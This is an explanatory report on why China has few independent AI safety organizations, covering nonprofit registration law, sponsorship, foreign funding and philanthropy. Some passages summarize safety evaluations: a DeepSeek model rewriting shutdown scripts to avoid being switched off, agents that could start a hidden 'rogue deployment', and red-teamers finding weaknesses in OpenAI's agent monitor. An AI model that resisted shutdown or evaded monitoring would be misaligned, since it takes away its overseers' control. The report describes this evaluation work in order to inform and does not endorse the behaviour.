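# Independent and Nonprofit AI Safety Organizations in China

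## Independent AI safety organizations and their nearest Chinese counterparts

An independent AI safety organization studies or tests advanced AI systems, belongs to no government, university or AI developer, and decides for itself what to research and publish. Most well-known ones are nonprofits in the United States and Britain. They concentrate on frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable AI models: help with building weapons, large cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system.

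China has several of the world's leading AI developers but very few independent AI safety organizations. Most of its AI safety research comes from universities and state-backed institutes. The podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in the country in July 2026 and reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese nonprofits have a much narrower scope than American ones, and that professors do the work he would have expected nonprofits to do. He also credited American nonprofits, and the few donors who backed them early, with producing more or less the whole Western AI safety field. Labenz was a visitor relaying private conversations, not survey results. Nobody seriously disputes the basic contrast, but people disagree about what causes it and whether it matters.

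### What the Western groups do

Independent safety organizations are best known for testing models. A third-party evaluator tests AI models it did not build, whether or not the developer pays. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) can do, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR's *Updates* include a September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, done before the model's release. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Apollo Research, in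 London, also tests frontier models, particularly for whether they deceive their users. Developers often summarize outside tests in a system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that they publish with a new model.

Other groups do technical research on making AI systems safer. Redwood Research, in California, works on ways to keep an AI system under control even if its goals are bad. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents inside the company, and had found several new weaknesses. FAR.AI, another American nonprofit, studies, among other things, how easily users can use prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Its head, Adam Gleave, told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's were easier,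 and Chinese models were easier still.

A third job is grading the companies rather than their models. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, convenes a panel of outside experts to give AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. The third edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies, and the panel found critical gaps in how they manage risk.

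Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provide shared offices and host programs that train newcomers to the field. When Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026, speakers at the launch repeatedly named Constellation and LISA as what they hoped to become, according to Labenz, who attended.

### Four lines of independence

Organizations call themselves "independent" fairly freely, and the word covers at least four things: legal form (who controls the organization and whose permission it needs to exist), funding (who could damage it by withdrawing money), choice of research, and freedom to publish (how far outsiders can delay, edit or block its findings). An organization may be much more independent in one of these respects than in another. METR and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and governance, are worth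 comparing because in 2026 each published an evaluation of a leading developer's model and called that evaluation independent.

*Legal form.* METR is a nonprofit that began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization at the end of 2023. Founders of such groups in the United States don't need a government sponsor, and outsiders can usually check a group's legal status. For example, *We are committed to transparency* gives the number under which FAR.AI holds 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities.

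Chinese law groups registered nonprofits under the term "social organizations", which covers membership associations, foundations and social service organizations. A social service organization provides services or research without having members, and is the form closest to an American research nonprofit. Under the rule of dual management, a nonprofit must register with the civil affairs authorities and also have a professional supervisory unit, a government or party body that agrees to sponsor and oversee it. Some kinds of nonprofit can register without a sponsor, which is called direct registration. The Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, governs what foreign nonprofits may do and fund in mainland China.

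Others' descriptions of Concordia AI don't establish whether it is legally a company or a nonprofit. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile of Concordia AI's founder, uses the usual description, a "Beijing-based social enterprise". Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a "startup", Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) calls it an "independent Beijing-based organization", and GovAI's *Brian Tse* gives its name as Concordia Consulting. A social enterprise is a business with a stated public purpose, but the term doesn't specify how the business is registered. Whether Concordia AI is a company matters because a company needs no professional supervisory unit. If it is one, its existence is evidence that a safety group can operate in Beijing, but not that one can register there as a nonprofit.

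METR depends on donations, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It has not accepted money from AI companies, which makes it about as financially independent as any organization in the field, but it still has some dependence on companies and governments. AI companies give it large amounts of free model use, the British government's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that it was open to some donations from employees of AI companies. The rule on METR's website is stricter and excludes all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

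Concordia AI, by contrast, takes money from developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and the two agreed on the payment beforehand so that it would not depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but Concordia AI could still hope to be hired again. That incentive is more worrying if such clients provide a large share of an evaluator's income. FAR.AI, which also does paid work for developers, caps their contribution at 10% of its revenue. Concordia AI's announcement of the DeepSeek assessment gives neither a fee nor a cap. Some Western groups also do paid work for developers. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that the group gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google.

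METR and Concordia AI both set much of their own research agenda. METR's recent output includes testimony to the US Senate and proposals for how outsiders should investigate AI incidents, none of which a client commissioned. Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers sensitive subjects such as Chinese export controls on AI and the country's talks with Washington. Its founder, Brian Tse, also holds advisory positions close to the institutions he writes about. According to Luma's *AI Governance in Singapore*, he advises the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, and is an expert member of an AI industry alliance. Such positions bring information and access. They may also discourage work on some topics, though that is a guess about incentives, and the newsletter shows no obvious sign of it.

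Access is the tighter constraint for METR, which cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer allows it. Evaluators of Chinese models have an advantage because many of those models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and outsiders can run and test the model without its help. If DeepSeek disliked Concordia AI's findings and ended the relationship, Concordia AI could still test any open-weight models DeepSeek released.

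*Freedom to publish.* On this line the comparison comes out the opposite way from what one might expect. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) stated at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Concordia AI states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto its findings. Some of those findings were unflattering. With its guardrails off, the DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests to avoid being switched off, and in 12% with guardrails on. (Concordia AI cautions that the model often seemed to recognize this sort of test as a test, so the percentages may not carry over to real use.)

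Concordia AI may appear freer than METR partly because it had less access. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw written reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, and answered questions about the company's practices. Concordia AI had only black-box access, meaning it sent the model inputs and saw the outputs. A developer that has shared no secrets has less reason to ask for a veto. METR's own terms have varied a good deal between negotiations. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no right to disclose findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude outside the companies. In its announcement of the 2026 study of four companies' internal models, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

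Concordia AI's assurance also concerns only DeepSeek. A Chinese organization has to consider the state as well as the client, and a contract with a developer can't determine what officials will tolerate.

### The Chinese bodies that come closest

The institutions that foreigners usually meet when they look for AI safety in China are not independent in the sense used here. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* lists government-linked bodies that do similar work to an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Two of the most important are the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests AI models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several such institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA),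 which, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo points out that the Shanghai laboratory may be the country's most capable evaluator, but it also builds its own frontier models and so would be judging its competitors.

Few organizations fall outside that group. Their legal form can only be confirmed in China's company and civil affairs registers, which were not checked for this report.

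- Concordia AI evaluates models, reports on Chinese AI policy, advises companies and organizes meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. It is a social enterprise by its usual description, with offices in Beijing and Singapore; its registered form is unconfirmed.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under the scientist Zeng Yi, works on which frontier risks evaluators should test for, and has produced a set of tests with the name ForesightSafety Bench. Its legal form is unconfirmed, and Triolo discusses it as part of the network of institutions that the Chinese government is assembling, which suggests that it stands nearer to the state than Concordia AI does.
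- The Center for Long-term AI, another of Zeng Yi's projects, is concerned with the more distant consequences of advanced AI. Whether it has a legal existence of its own, apart from the institutions where its researchers work, is likewise unconfirmed.
- SuperCLUE is the most familiar of the private benchmark groups, which rank language models by their scores on standard sets of questions, in this case in Chinese. It operates outside the ministries, but its legal form is unconfirmed too.
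- Fangcun belongs to a newer class of startups that offer safety evaluation as a business. "Startup" implies a company with owners, though here again the registration is unconfirmed.

No organization on this list is clearly a Chinese equivalent of METR, a nonprofit that is funded by donations, tests frontier models and answers to neither the state nor the developers. Concordia AI does the most similar work. SuperCLUE and Fangcun are private, but a private firm that sells to developers is even less financially independent of them.

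### Four views of the gap

One explanation is that law and politics keep independent groups from forming or from staying independent. Groups need an official sponsor, and the state limits foreign money and distrusts organized advocacy. If this is right, more funding would change little, because founders would still need permission.

Others emphasize funding. China has few donors who will pay for speculative or unpopular research, and talented researchers can find better pay and safer careers in companies or universities. If this is right, a few committed donors could make new groups possible under the current rules.

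Another view is that the gap matters less than it seems, because universities and state institutes already do AI safety work. They have researchers, computing power and the attention of officials, and a small nonprofit might add little besides its independence.

The remaining view is that commercial evaluators will fill the gap. Developers and their business customers need someone to check models, and DeepSeek's commission to Concordia AI may be an early example of a market that could support evaluators without philanthropy.

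These views can overlap, since law and money could both keep the sector small, but they disagree on questions of fact. If Beijing in practice gives independent groups considerable room to operate, the legal explanation becomes weaker and the financial one stronger. If foreign assessors, or groups based in Singapore or Hong Kong, can do the work from outside, the lack of domestic nonprofits matters less, whatever its cause. The case for relying on universities, state institutes or paid evaluators depends on what work they leave undone, especially work that a ministry or paying client would rather nobody did.

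## The case that law and political control keep the sector small

An American who wants to start an AI safety nonprofit files some forms and then looks for money. A Chinese founder usually first needs a government or party body to agree to take responsibility for the new group, and that body has good reasons to refuse. People who blame law and politics for the shortage of independent groups argue that the rules make every new group a liability for some official, and that founders who go around the rules lose either funding or independence. This could be true even if Beijing has not banned such groups and does not dislike AI safety.

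If this explanation is right, much of the evidence will be missing, because a group that can't find a sponsor doesn't file an application, and so there is no rejection to record. The remaining evidence is the rules themselves and a few documented cases of how officials apply them.

### Finding a sponsor

A research group without members would normally register as a social service organization. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) puts their number at about 489,000 at the end of 2024, more than half of all registered social organizations in China.

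Under dual management, a founder needs approval from a sponsor, called the professional supervisory unit, before applying to the civil affairs authorities. The civil affairs department of the western province of Qinghai set out both stages in its draft *Implementing Opinions on Private Non-Enterprise Units* (2024), whose title uses the older name for social service organizations. The sponsor examines the charter, funds, premises and staff qualifications. Civil affairs officials then vet the name, purpose, founders and sources of funds, and visit the office.

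Qinghai's rules say that a group's work should in principle fall under a single sponsor, and they tell officials to look harder at any group whose work crosses fields. This would be awkward for an AI safety group that tests models for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, because its work would involve several ministries and none has an obvious duty to sponsor it. The authorities may also turn down a group if a similar one already exists in the same area and they see no need for another. That could prevent the kind of overlap found in the West among METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which makes it easier to catch one group's mistakes.

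### Why an official would rather not

National policy gives sponsors many duties. *Opinions on Reforming the Management System for Social Organizations* (2016), issued by the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet), makes the sponsor responsible for a group's political education, party-building, finances, personnel, seminars, foreign contacts and overseas donations. The sponsor must also inspect the group every year, help investigate any wrongdoing, and oversee the liquidation if the group closes. In a Sichuan briefing, *Important 2025 Policies on Managing Social Organizations*, Song Yongjun counted nine duties for the sponsor and eleven for the registration authority.

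The sponsor gets little in return. Most of the credit for a group's success goes to the group, but the official who signed has to explain why if it embarrasses a company that the government wants to promote, or accepts money from a foreign foundation that later falls out of favor. This imbalance is inferred from the list of duties, but it fits a case that ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society, documented. A foreign nonprofit wanted to run a short project with a registered Chinese nonprofit, which passed the paperwork to its own sponsor. After deliberating for several weeks, the sponsor declined to sign the cover memo because it lacked "internal guidance", though it said it might be able to sign later. The papers never reached the police office that was supposed to decide on them, and the foreign group looked for another partner.

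Nobody in that story objected to the project. The foreign nonprofit could not tell whether the sponsor lacked guidance or didn't want the risk, but the difference hardly matters to a founder.

The most relevant fieldwork is Timothy Hildebrandt's *The political economy of social organization registration in China* (2011), which covers Chinese groups working on the environment, HIV/AIDS, and gay and lesbian rights. Some of these groups did not seek registration, even though it might be expected to help them avoid trouble with the government. Hildebrandt argues that officials and groups both face conflicting political and economic incentives, and that registered groups still face heavy interference. So some groups never became registered nonprofits because their founders decided that registration wasn't worth having. This is consistent with the legal view, since the rules make registration unattractive,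 but it means that sponsors' refusals don't fully explain why there are so few nonprofits. Hildebrandt's groups are also an imperfect guide to AI safety, because none of them did computer science and an official would probably find model testing easier to defend than gay rights.

### What registration commits a group to

Registration brings party-building, which means setting up a Communist Party organization inside the group and running party activities through it. A group too small for its own party organization may get an outside instructor or liaison officer. Under the 2016 opinions, the party organization gives its views on important decisions, major activities, large spending, large donations and anything involving foreigners. For a group that evaluates AI models, these matters could plausibly include accepting a foreign grant or publishing a finding that a leading Chinese model failed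 a dangerous-capability test.

Inspectors check whether groups meet party-building requirements. In Nanjing, *Review Standards for the Annual Inspection of Social Organizations* lists 16 faults that can keep a social service organization from getting a clean result, and the third is a lack of required party organization or party work. In Chongqing, according to the city's civil affairs bureau, a group's annual report must cover party-building, finances, foreign-related activity and any hidden risks the group has identified in itself. The group's sponsor reviews the report first. A group that misses the deadline is put on a list of abnormal organizations.

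The duties have grown since 2016. In *Opinions on Strengthening the Standardization of Social Organizations* (2024), the Ministry of Civil Affairs and four other national bodies called for putting political criteria first when vetting a group's leaders. They also asked sponsors to set up reporting systems for important meetings, personnel changes, large payments, foreign contacts and overseas donations.

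Some local rules also let a sponsor put a group's registration at risk by withdrawing. The *Interim Measures for Science and Technology Private Non-Enterprise Units* (2025), issued by the science commission of Shanghai's Fengxian District, require a group to deregister if its sponsor withdraws and it can't find another within 90 days. A director who knows this may avoid unwelcome findings even without an explicit warning.

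Most of what an evaluator does is not politically forbidden. ICNL lists advocacy, labor, gender and sexuality, religion, and ethnic minority affairs as informally barred fields, while groups that provide services the state wants have an easier time. Testing models for cyberattack skills is unrelated to most of these fields, but safety work can overlap with advocacy. Officials can treat policy campaigning as outside a group's approved purposes, and several common activities of Western safety groups, such as publicly grading companies or pressing legislators for stricter rules, closely resemble campaigning.

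The Charity Law of 2016 helped groups that had already registered by letting more of them raise money from the public and promising better tax treatment for donors. Some people had hoped it would also end dual management, but it didn't. The legislature amended the law in December 2023, effective September 2024, and Article 4 now opens with the principle that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The amendment probably changed less than it seems to, because groups already had party-building duties, but it removed any doubt about whether those duties were temporary. Only 13,600 organizations, about 1.5% of the sector, had formal charitable status at the end of 2023.

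### Foreign grants

The Overseas NGO Law makes it difficult for a Chinese founder to raise money from the donors behind the Western groups. It moved oversight of foreign nonprofits from the Ministry of Civil Affairs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It also covers organizations from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so a Hong Kong foundation faces the same procedure as an American one.

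The law gives organizations from outside the mainland two ways to operate there, one of which is to open a representative office. According to ChinaFile's guide, which is based mostly on information from 2018 and 2019, the parent organization must have worked outside the mainland for at least two years. It must find a government or quasi-government sponsor that is on the police ministry's list or has the ministry's express consent, and then apply to the provincial police. A prospective sponsor has no deadline for replying and no published standard for deciding, and by one account nobody can appeal its decision. ChinaFile knew of no application for an office that officials had openly rejected. Instead, organizations failed to find a sponsor, or they applied and heard nothing for months.

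The police stay involved after registration. In Beijing, they assign each registered foreign group an officer who advises it on how to break its annual plan into smaller activities. The group must also submit an annual report and audited accounts, and hire its Chinese staff through a Chinese personnel agency.

A foreign group's other option is a temporary activity, which can last at most a year. The group needs a Chinese partner, and the two file their joint plans with the police. The partner has to be a state agency, a "people's organization" such as the Women's Federation, a public institution such as a university, or a registered social organization. Companies do not qualify. If the partner is a social organization, its sponsor can block the filing, as happened in the stalled case above.

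Foreign groups must also send money by a set route. A group with an office in China must send funds from headquarters to the bank account it has reported to the police, and from there to its Chinese partner. One foundation paid its partners directly from headquarters, and a Beijing police official later cited this to other foreign groups as an example of illegal use of funds. For a temporary activity, the money goes into the Chinese partner's account, and the partner must keep separate books for it.

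The law exempts foreign schools, academic organizations, and research institutions in natural science and engineering from registering or filing when they cooperate with Chinese bodies of the same type. A foreign university can therefore start a joint safety project with Tsinghua University fairly freely, but the same project with a small Chinese nonprofit would come under the law. This steers foreign partners toward universities, whether or not the drafters intended it.

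### Registering as a company

Many Chinese groups avoid these controls by registering as businesses, as Concordia AI may have done. Others attach themselves to a university or stay unregistered. Estimates of the number of these informal groups range from a few hundred thousand to a few million, depending on the definition. With so many groups, it is hard to argue that the law stops people from organizing altogether.

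A company is faster to set up than a nonprofit because the founder deals with the business registry and doesn't have to find an official willing to sign, a stage with no time limit. A company can also charge for its work and doesn't need anyone's approval for its board.

The clearest cost is foreign philanthropy, since a company can't be the Chinese partner for a temporary activity. According to ICNL, numerous foreign nonprofits have confirmed that they can no longer legally fund groups registered as businesses. (The law is about nonprofits, so it shouldn't stop a foreign company from simply buying a test.)

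Registering as a company rather than a nonprofit brings a tax disadvantage, but it is easy to exaggerate. A nonprofit with tax-exempt status pays no income tax on donations, while a company must count them as income. However, a small research company that spends all its money on salaries and computing will have little profit to tax. The greater disadvantage is that donors to a company can't deduct their gifts, but donors to a new nonprofit may not be able to either. ICNL states that a group needs a rating of at least 3A, on an official scale that runs up to 5A, before its donors can claim a deduction. Under the ministry's *Measures for the Evaluation of Social Organizations* (2026), a group can first apply for a rating two years after registering. For those two years, most new nonprofits would have little advantage over a company in attracting donors who care about tax. After that the advantage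 grows, and a nonprofit with charitable status can also apply to raise money from the public, which a company can't do.

The effect of company registration on donors' trust is harder to measure. A social service organization's charter must say that nobody may take its surplus, as Shanghai's *Notice on Matters Related to the Registration of Social Service Organizations* (2025) expressly states. A company's owners can make the same promise and later change their minds. Nonprofit groups registered as companies often send donors extra documentation to show that they aren't making a profit.

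Staying unregistered is much riskier. Civil affairs authorities banned 203 illegal social organizations in 2025, and another 660 dissolved under official persuasion or on their own (Li Yumei, *203 Illegal Social Organizations Banned Last Year*, 2026). Most of the named examples had grand titles, such as the "China Low-Altitude Economy Alliance", and the campaign mainly targeted groups that pretended to have official backing. A quiet reading group on AI risk is a less likely target. But official guidance asks companies not to give illegal organizations premises or services, internet platforms not to host them, and banks not to handle their money (Li Yumei, 2025). A group that needs to rent computing power could do little under these restrictions.

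### Ten people and a foreign grant

Suppose ten researchers in Beijing want to test AI models and publish the results, and an American foundation without an office in China offers them $1 million over two years. They have four realistic options.

| Route | Who has to agree | Can the grant reach the group? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social service organization | A sponsor, then the civil affairs authorities | Yes, through a temporary activity | Continuing oversight by the sponsor |
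| Foreign representative office | An approved sponsor, then the Beijing police | Yes, through the office's reported account | The group becomes part of a foreign organization |
| University center | The university | Yes, with the university as partner | The university has the last word |
| Company | The business registry | No | Foreign grants and deductible donations |

The social service organization is closest to what the researchers want, though ten staff might be too few in some places. Qinghai's draft would require 30 full-time staff for a group registered with the province and 15 for one registered with a city, so the researchers would have to register there with a county or district, where the minimum is five. Start-up capital is a smaller problem. Shanghai generally asks for 100,000 yuan (around $14,000) at city level. Beijing sets its own terms, but the sponsor is likely to be the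 hard part there too. A temporary activity can last no more than a year, so the foundation would have to file twice to pay out a two-year grant. The sponsor would then need to approve the group and, separately, each year's money, and the researchers would have to hire people in the first year without knowing whether they could pay them in the second.

They can't open a representative office themselves, because only an established foreign organization can have one. The foundation could open an office and employ them. They would then be working for an American organization under police supervision, testing Chinese AI models for weapons risks while relations between the two countries are poor. Few sponsors seem likely to agree to that. The law also bars foreign nonprofits from for-profit activities, so the office might not be able to charge developers for tests.

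A university center is probably the fastest way to start without losing the grant. Universities don't need a professional supervisory unit and can be partners for a temporary activity. If the money came through a foreign university's joint project instead of a foundation, the exemption for academic exchange might remove the need for a police filing. But the center would not be a separate legal entity. The university would employ the researchers, hold the money and decide what to do if a ministry complained about a paper.

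As a company, they could start quickly, choose their own projects and sell their services, but they would have to turn down the $1 million.

The reasonably quick routes all require the researchers to give up either the grant or their independence. A social service organization would let them keep both, but only if they found an unusually willing official. This is about the strongest form of the legal case, and it depends heavily on where the money comes from. If a Chinese entrepreneur offered the ten researchers 7 million yuan, they could register a company and start work. The donor would lose a tax deduction and the researchers would have to explain their motives, but the rules above would not stop them.

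### The 2013 reforms

The main difficulty for the legal view is that China has already relaxed the sponsorship rule for some science groups. In April 2013 Beijing let four types of organization, including science and technology organizations, register without a sponsor, as Wei Mingyan reported in *4 types of social orgs can now directly register in Beijing* (2013). If direct registration still works and covers AI safety, much of the argument about reluctant officials no longer holds.

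The reform has stalled nationally. The 2016 opinions endorsed direct registration but limited the science category to groups doing academic research and exchange in natural science and engineering. Groups outside the listed categories stayed under dual management. In 2018 the Ministry of Civil Affairs published a draft regulation that would have written direct registration into the national rules. ICNL's *Before & After 2016* marks that change as tentative, and it remains so because the ministry has left the draft off its legislative agendas since 2024, including the one from June 2026. The State Council revised its regulations on membership associations in March 2026, but according to LexisNexis' *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026), the changes mainly concern how such groups merge and close.

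Without a national rule, whether a group can register directly depends on the city and sometimes on the district. Shanghai's civil affairs bureau (2024) renewed direct registration until March 2029, keeping the same narrow definition of a science group and promising to decide within 30 working days. Four months later, the civil affairs bureau of Changshou (2024), a district of Chongqing, abolished direct registration and returned to strict dual management. Changshou's earlier policy had been more generous than the national one because it also covered technical consulting and the evaluation of research results. Qinghai's draft from the same year would also require dual management until the ministry issues new policy, and it calls for closer supervision of groups that registered directly during earlier trials.

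Even in Shanghai, it isn't always clear whether a science group can register directly. Fengxian district's 2025 rules define science groups in almost the same words as the city's direct-registration rules, but require them to get approval from the district science commission first. A later article exempts any group that ought to register directly. An applicant could reasonably read these rules either way and would in practice have to ask an official which reading applied.

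It is unclear whether Beijing, where most of the relevant people are, still lets science groups apply directly, without a sponsor. An undated flow chart from the city's civil affairs bureau lists a sponsor's approval among the papers that a nonprofit care home for the elderly must submit, although help for the elderly is also on the national list for direct registration. This is weak evidence that Beijing still requires sponsors for science groups, because care homes have their own regulators.

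*The Logic of Changes in China's Social Organization Management System* (Li Jian, Tong Yulin and Song Lizhu, 2024) describes a general pattern of loosening followed by tightening. Based on policy documents and interviews with officials who manage social organizations, it concludes that the system's basic ideas and its institutional arrangements are still inconsistent with each other. A founder who relied on direct registration would be relying on a local policy that might soon end.

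None of these rules mentions AI safety, so whether an AI safety group qualifies is open to interpretation. A group that develops tests for dangerous capabilities, publishes its methods and holds workshops is doing academic research and exchange in an engineering field, and would have a decent argument for qualifying in Shanghai. A group that mainly sells tests to developers is providing a service, which fits the national definition less well, although Fengxian counts testing among the activities of a science nonprofit. A group that studies regulation or publicly ranks companies almost certainly falls outside natural science and engineering, and would need a sponsor.

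Direct registration would help the first kind of group considerably, because no single official would have to answer for it. The state would still oversee the group, since civil affairs officials can consult other departments before deciding whether to register it, and party-building requirements and annual inspections still apply.

The legal view also has to explain why China has so many technology-focused nonprofits. There were more than 24,000 at the end of 2023, according to a Ministry of Civil Affairs official cited in Li Lei's *Chinese NGOs aim to make bigger intl impact* (2024). The usual reply is that most of these are nothing like METR. The one that Li describes at length, for example, is the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a learned society with more than 170,000 members that runs conferences, publishes journals and recommends people to government bodies. ICNL adds that the government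 created many registered associations and foundations or keeps close ties with them. This is a fair point about independence, but a great many of the 24,000 must still have found an official willing to sign. Beijing has also built its own network of AI safety institutions, so a technical group would not be asking a sponsor to defend something the government opposes. The rules account well for the lack of foreign-funded and campaigning groups, but much less well for how few Chinese founders have set up a technical testing group with Chinese money, either under a friendly science commission or as a company with no sponsor.

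## The case that money and careers are the tighter limit

A founder in Beijing with Chinese money can register a company, hire researchers and start testing models without a sponsor, but hardly anyone has. People who see money and careers as the tighter limit think this is because few people offer Chinese funding, and because a good researcher would have to give up a secure career for a short contract. They think that if someone funded them, groups would soon find a legal form, though perhaps an awkward one.

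Nick Corvino made the main recent statement of this argument in an essay published on October 5, 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. According to his Carnegie Endowment profile, Corvino is a visiting researcher at a Washington think tank, where he works on China, AI and biosecurity. He was previously a policy analyst at ChinaTalk. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) summarizes the essay as arguing that limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs leave independent safety researchers with few career options. Corvino described their funding as "basically no money".

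Corvino thinks the funding structure and the rules for nonprofits both push people toward established institutions. The claim that money is the *tighter* limit goes further, because it implies that more groups would form under the present rules if donors appeared.

CSAGI, a Chinese group working on mathematical foundations for AI safety, blamed its slow progress on a lack of funding and limited intellectual resources, and its website later went offline. This small case supports the argument only weakly, because struggling projects often blame money. Still, CSAGI had got as far as doing research, and it complained about a lack of resources rather than a missing permit.

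### Who gives, and to what

The best national figures on donations come from *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data. According to EconoTimes, it estimated that Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received money and goods worth 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2023. Companies gave 115.6 billion yuan, or 76.58%, and individuals gave 33.9 billion, or 22.42%. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or 9.65%.

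In the United States, individuals gave about two thirds of the total that year and companies only about 7%. This difference probably matters more to AI safety than the totals do. The Cognitive Revolution describes the American pattern as a few odd people convincing one wealthy patron and then pursuing an unpopular idea for a decade. A patron spending their own money can risk being wrong or looking foolish. A company's managers have to justify a donation to shareholders, and in China they also have to consider how officials will see it. A gift to a flood relief fund or a famous university is much easier to explain than a gift to ten people who think AI might escape human control.

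The Chinese companies with the most interest in AI would also be awkward donors. Tencent, for example, builds its own models, and *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that Tencent was backing DeepSeek's new funding round. An evaluator that depended on Tencent's donations would be assessing the products of its donor and of a company its donor had invested in.

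*Giving China 2024* can't show how much money reaches AI safety, because its research category doesn't identify AI safety. Its figures are also for 2023, when Chinese researchers published only a couple of frontier safety papers a month, compared with 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. It counts donations to social organizations and Red Cross bodies, so it would presumably miss a gift to a group registered as a company. It also counts donated goods, which can't be used to pay salaries.

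Even a perfect set of categories might not help, because the sums are so small. The ten researchers in the earlier example needed 7 million yuan over two years, or 3.5 million a year. *Giving China 2024* reports percentages to two decimal places, and 0.01 percentage points represents about 15 million yuan, so four such groups could appear or disappear without changing the last digit.

China is unlikely to be short of money for this work, since the ten researchers' annual budget is about 1/4,000 of what donors gave to scientific research in 2023. "No money" must mean that nobody with money has chosen to spend it on this work.

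No Chinese foundation or prize seems to have announced a program on frontier risks. The closest alternatives are general science awards. Tencent has committed 10 billion yuan over ten years to the New Cornerstone program, which supports senior scientists. It also pays for the Xplorer Prize, which gives younger scientists 3 million yuan each over five years. Both let winners choose their own research, which is close to what a safety researcher would want, and a professor who works on AI safety might win one. But the awards go to individuals with strong records and full-time posts, so a new organization could not receive them.

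Companies have far more money available. According to Peng, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, nearly six times what all Chinese donors gave to scientific research in 2023. Some company money goes to safety. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by the Beijing developer Z.ai. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.) Even if the true figure is a small fraction of that, it would probably exceed the combined budgets of all independent safety groups in China. But Z.ai would still decide which results to publish, and a researcher there could not study DeepSeek's failures as freely as METR studies OpenAI's.

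### Why state science money rarely reaches an outsider

Chinese researchers depend mostly on public money, and AI safety is a respectable subject for a grant application. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research, has a major research plan on explainable AI. The difficulty for an independent group is how the money is awarded.

Scientists apply to the foundation through a host institution registered with it. Universities, research institutes and other public-interest bodies can register as hosts if they are separate legal entities and do basic research. A social service organization could therefore qualify in principle, but an ordinary company can't. Founders who register a company to avoid needing a sponsor also lose access to the largest source of money for basic research, which makes the legal and financial explanations harder to separate.

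A scientist without a host can ask an unrelated registered institution to act as one, but that institution must then supervise the project and its spending. Few university administrators have much reason to do this for a stranger, particularly one who wants to publish unflattering tests of Chinese models. The applicant also needs a doctorate, a senior professional title, or recommendations from two senior specialists in the field. Many capable people at Western safety groups have no doctorate, but people like them could still qualify through recommendations.

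The grants are also poorly suited to independent groups. A typical award for an early-career scientist is about 300,000 yuan over three years, or roughly $14,000 a year. The money can pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and people hired for the project, but it generally doesn't cover the salaries of the host institution's permanent staff. This suits a lecturer whose university already provides a salary, an office and students. An independent group would have to find those elsewhere before the grant was useful.

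The national key research and development programs make larger awards and are open to companies. Ministries publish a list of topics, and teams bid for them, often as a consortium of universities, institutes and firms. An applicant generally needs to have been a legal entity for at least a year and to show that it has the necessary people and equipment. A new group could join a consortium as a junior partner, but it would then be working on a topic chosen by officials, which is a poor fit for an organization meant to look for problems that officials and developers have missed.

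Local governments are more flexible. Cities and districts compete to attract AI firms by offering cheap offices, subsidies and vouchers for computing power, and a small testing company could qualify for some of these. Cities also fund whole institutions. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as a nonprofit research organization established in 2018 to do cutting-edge research and build Beijing's AI ecosystem. BAAI was among the first Chinese organizations to develop large language models.

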